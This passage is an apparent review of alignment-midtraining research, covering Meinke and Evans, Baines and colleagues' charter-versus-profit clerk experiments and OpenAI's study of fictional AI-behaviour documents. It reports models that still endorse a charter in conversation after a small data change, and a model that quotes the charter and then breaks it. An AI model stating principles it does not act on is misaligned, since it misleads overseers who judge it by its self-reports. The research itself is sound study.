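An early study, *Tell, Don't Show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023), found that written statements had little influence. Meinke and Evans fine-tuned Llama-2 7B Chat on conversations in which it refused to give medical advice. They also trained it on many rewordings of statements that chatbots should answer questions about certain body parts that never came up in the conversations. These statements raised the log-odds of answering such questions by 0.58 nats. Meinke and Evans equate this with a rise from 1% to 3%, but 0.58 nats would raise a probability of 1% only to about 1.8%.

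One experiment tested the effect of model size using short profiles of teachers. In one version, about 80% of the European teachers in the examples were men, but a separate statement said that nearly all teachers in some other European country were women. The statement's effect was 0.31 nats in a GPT-3 model with 0.4 billion parameters and 0.52 nats in one with 175 billion. Starting from a probability of 20%, 0.52 nats raises the chance of a female teacher to about 30%, whereas a model that relied fully on the statement would be near 90%. Increasing the model's size more than 400-fold therefore made little difference. The effect was larger in Llama-2, at 1.46 nats for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.99 for the 13-billion one, so size was not the main factor.

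The effects were small but depended on meaning. They shrank but did not disappear when the statements used "men" and "women" instead of "male" and "female", and when the statements named only a country's cities while the test named the country. Simple word matching can't explain these results.

### Changing the documents and keeping the examples

More recent experiments use far more text. In midtraining, developers train a model on documents after pre-training and before teaching it to act as an assistant. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) changed the documents while keeping the fine-tuning examples fixed, which is the test missing for deliberative alignment.

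Researchers invented a world in which AI clerks assign ships' crews to trading runs. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter, with rules about qualifications and whose turn it is. The other described clerks who maximise profit. The two sets shared a plan, titles, formats and intended readers, and the same model wrote both versions of each document. After midtraining and ordinary chat training, all the models were trained on the same 8,192 examples. The charter and profit favoured the same crew in every example, so the models couldn't learn from them which motive to follow.

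When the two motives later favoured different crews, the version of GLM-4.5-Air (110 billion parameters) that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, while the version that had read about profit chose the most profitable crew 92% of the time. Only the content of the documents differed, so this is strong evidence that a model can use a described standard to interpret a set of examples. Gemma models with 12 and 27 billion parameters showed the same pattern, but one with 4 billion was unaffected.

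The effect weakened sharply when Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with cases that favoured the other motive. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13% in one model, and profit-seeking fell from 92% to 46% in the other. As with label words, the model's prior determines the outcome when the examples are neutral, but a small amount of clear evidence can outweigh it. This helps explain why the result differs from that of Meinke and Evans, whose examples pointed away from the statements. Meinke and Evans also used hundreds of statements, while Baines and colleagues trained on 190 million tokens of documents.

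After the 2% change, the model still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so a developer who asked about its principles would have noticed no difference.

Documents gave more protection in another experiment. Baines and colleagues reproduced work by Chloe Li and colleagues, who trained models on documents explaining a specification and then fine-tuned them on answers that followed it. When 2% of the answers were changed to violate the specification, a Qwen2.5 model misbehaved in 31% of tests if it had been trained on the documents and in 65% if it had not. When 20% were changed, the model trained on the documents misbehaved in 67% of tests, the same rate as the original model.

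They also checked whether documents really change what a model learns from later examples. Documents may simply make a model like something more, whether or not any fine-tuning follows. To remove that direct effect, they calculated

interaction = T(both) − T(fine-tuning only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

where T is the strength of the trait. If the four scores were 0.60, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.30, the interaction would be 0.15. In one set of runs, the documents linked a fondness for cream cheese to either affordability or America, and the fine-tuning taught the models to favour cream cheese. Across six models and two values, the interaction was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases, marginal in one, and indistinguishable from zero in five. Most of these results come from a single training run each, so the pattern across models is more reliable than any one number.

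### Rules that the examples never show

Developers want written standards mainly for situations they can't demonstrate. Baines and colleagues tested such situations by fine-tuning models on examples that clearly followed the charter but used only five of its seven deciding rules. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two rules 53% of the time with charter documents and 19% without them. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma model followed them 37% of the time with the documents and 26% without.

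Even these gains came partly from demonstrations, because about half of the documents worked through a particular case. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the worked cases for the two rules with general descriptions. In a separate run, they removed the worked cases for every rule and fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on the neutral examples. Charter-following was 22% without charter documents, 37% with descriptions alone, and 65% with the full set, so descriptions alone produced about a third of the full set's gain.

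Fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to follow rules that are missing from the fine-tuning examples. The same researchers invented a programming language, "Python 4", and midtrained models on documents about it. GLM-4.5-Air then used four of the language's unusual rules in 75% of the relevant tests. After fine-tuning on 1,024 examples, mostly programs that used four other rules, that figure fell to 50%. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, it fell from 48% to 9%. A model may learn from a rule's absence in the examples that the rule doesn't apply.

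Baines and colleagues found that reminding the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model to follow the charter, which they mentioned only by name, hardly changed its choices, whereas listing the rules in the prompt made it follow them more often. Models also failed to act on rules they could recall. After reinforcement learning on the neutral cases, a model that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheaper crew.

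OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) compares documents with opposite messages in a more realistic setting. The researchers trained one copy of a model similar in size to o4-mini on 230,000 fictional accounts of AI systems behaving well, and another on the same number of accounts of systems behaving badly. A third copy was trained on neither. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copy trained on good behavior scored best and the one trained on bad behavior scored worst, as expected, but on agent tasks the three copies' average scores were indistinguishable.

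On chat tests, both sets of documents led to behaviour at least as good as the third copy's, and on one benchmark the accounts of bad behaviour helped more than those of good behaviour. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have worked by making alignment a more prominent topic for the model, however the AI systems in them behaved. If so, the model responded more to the documents' topic than to what they recommended, much as inoculated models can react to a prompt's topic even when the prompt negates it.
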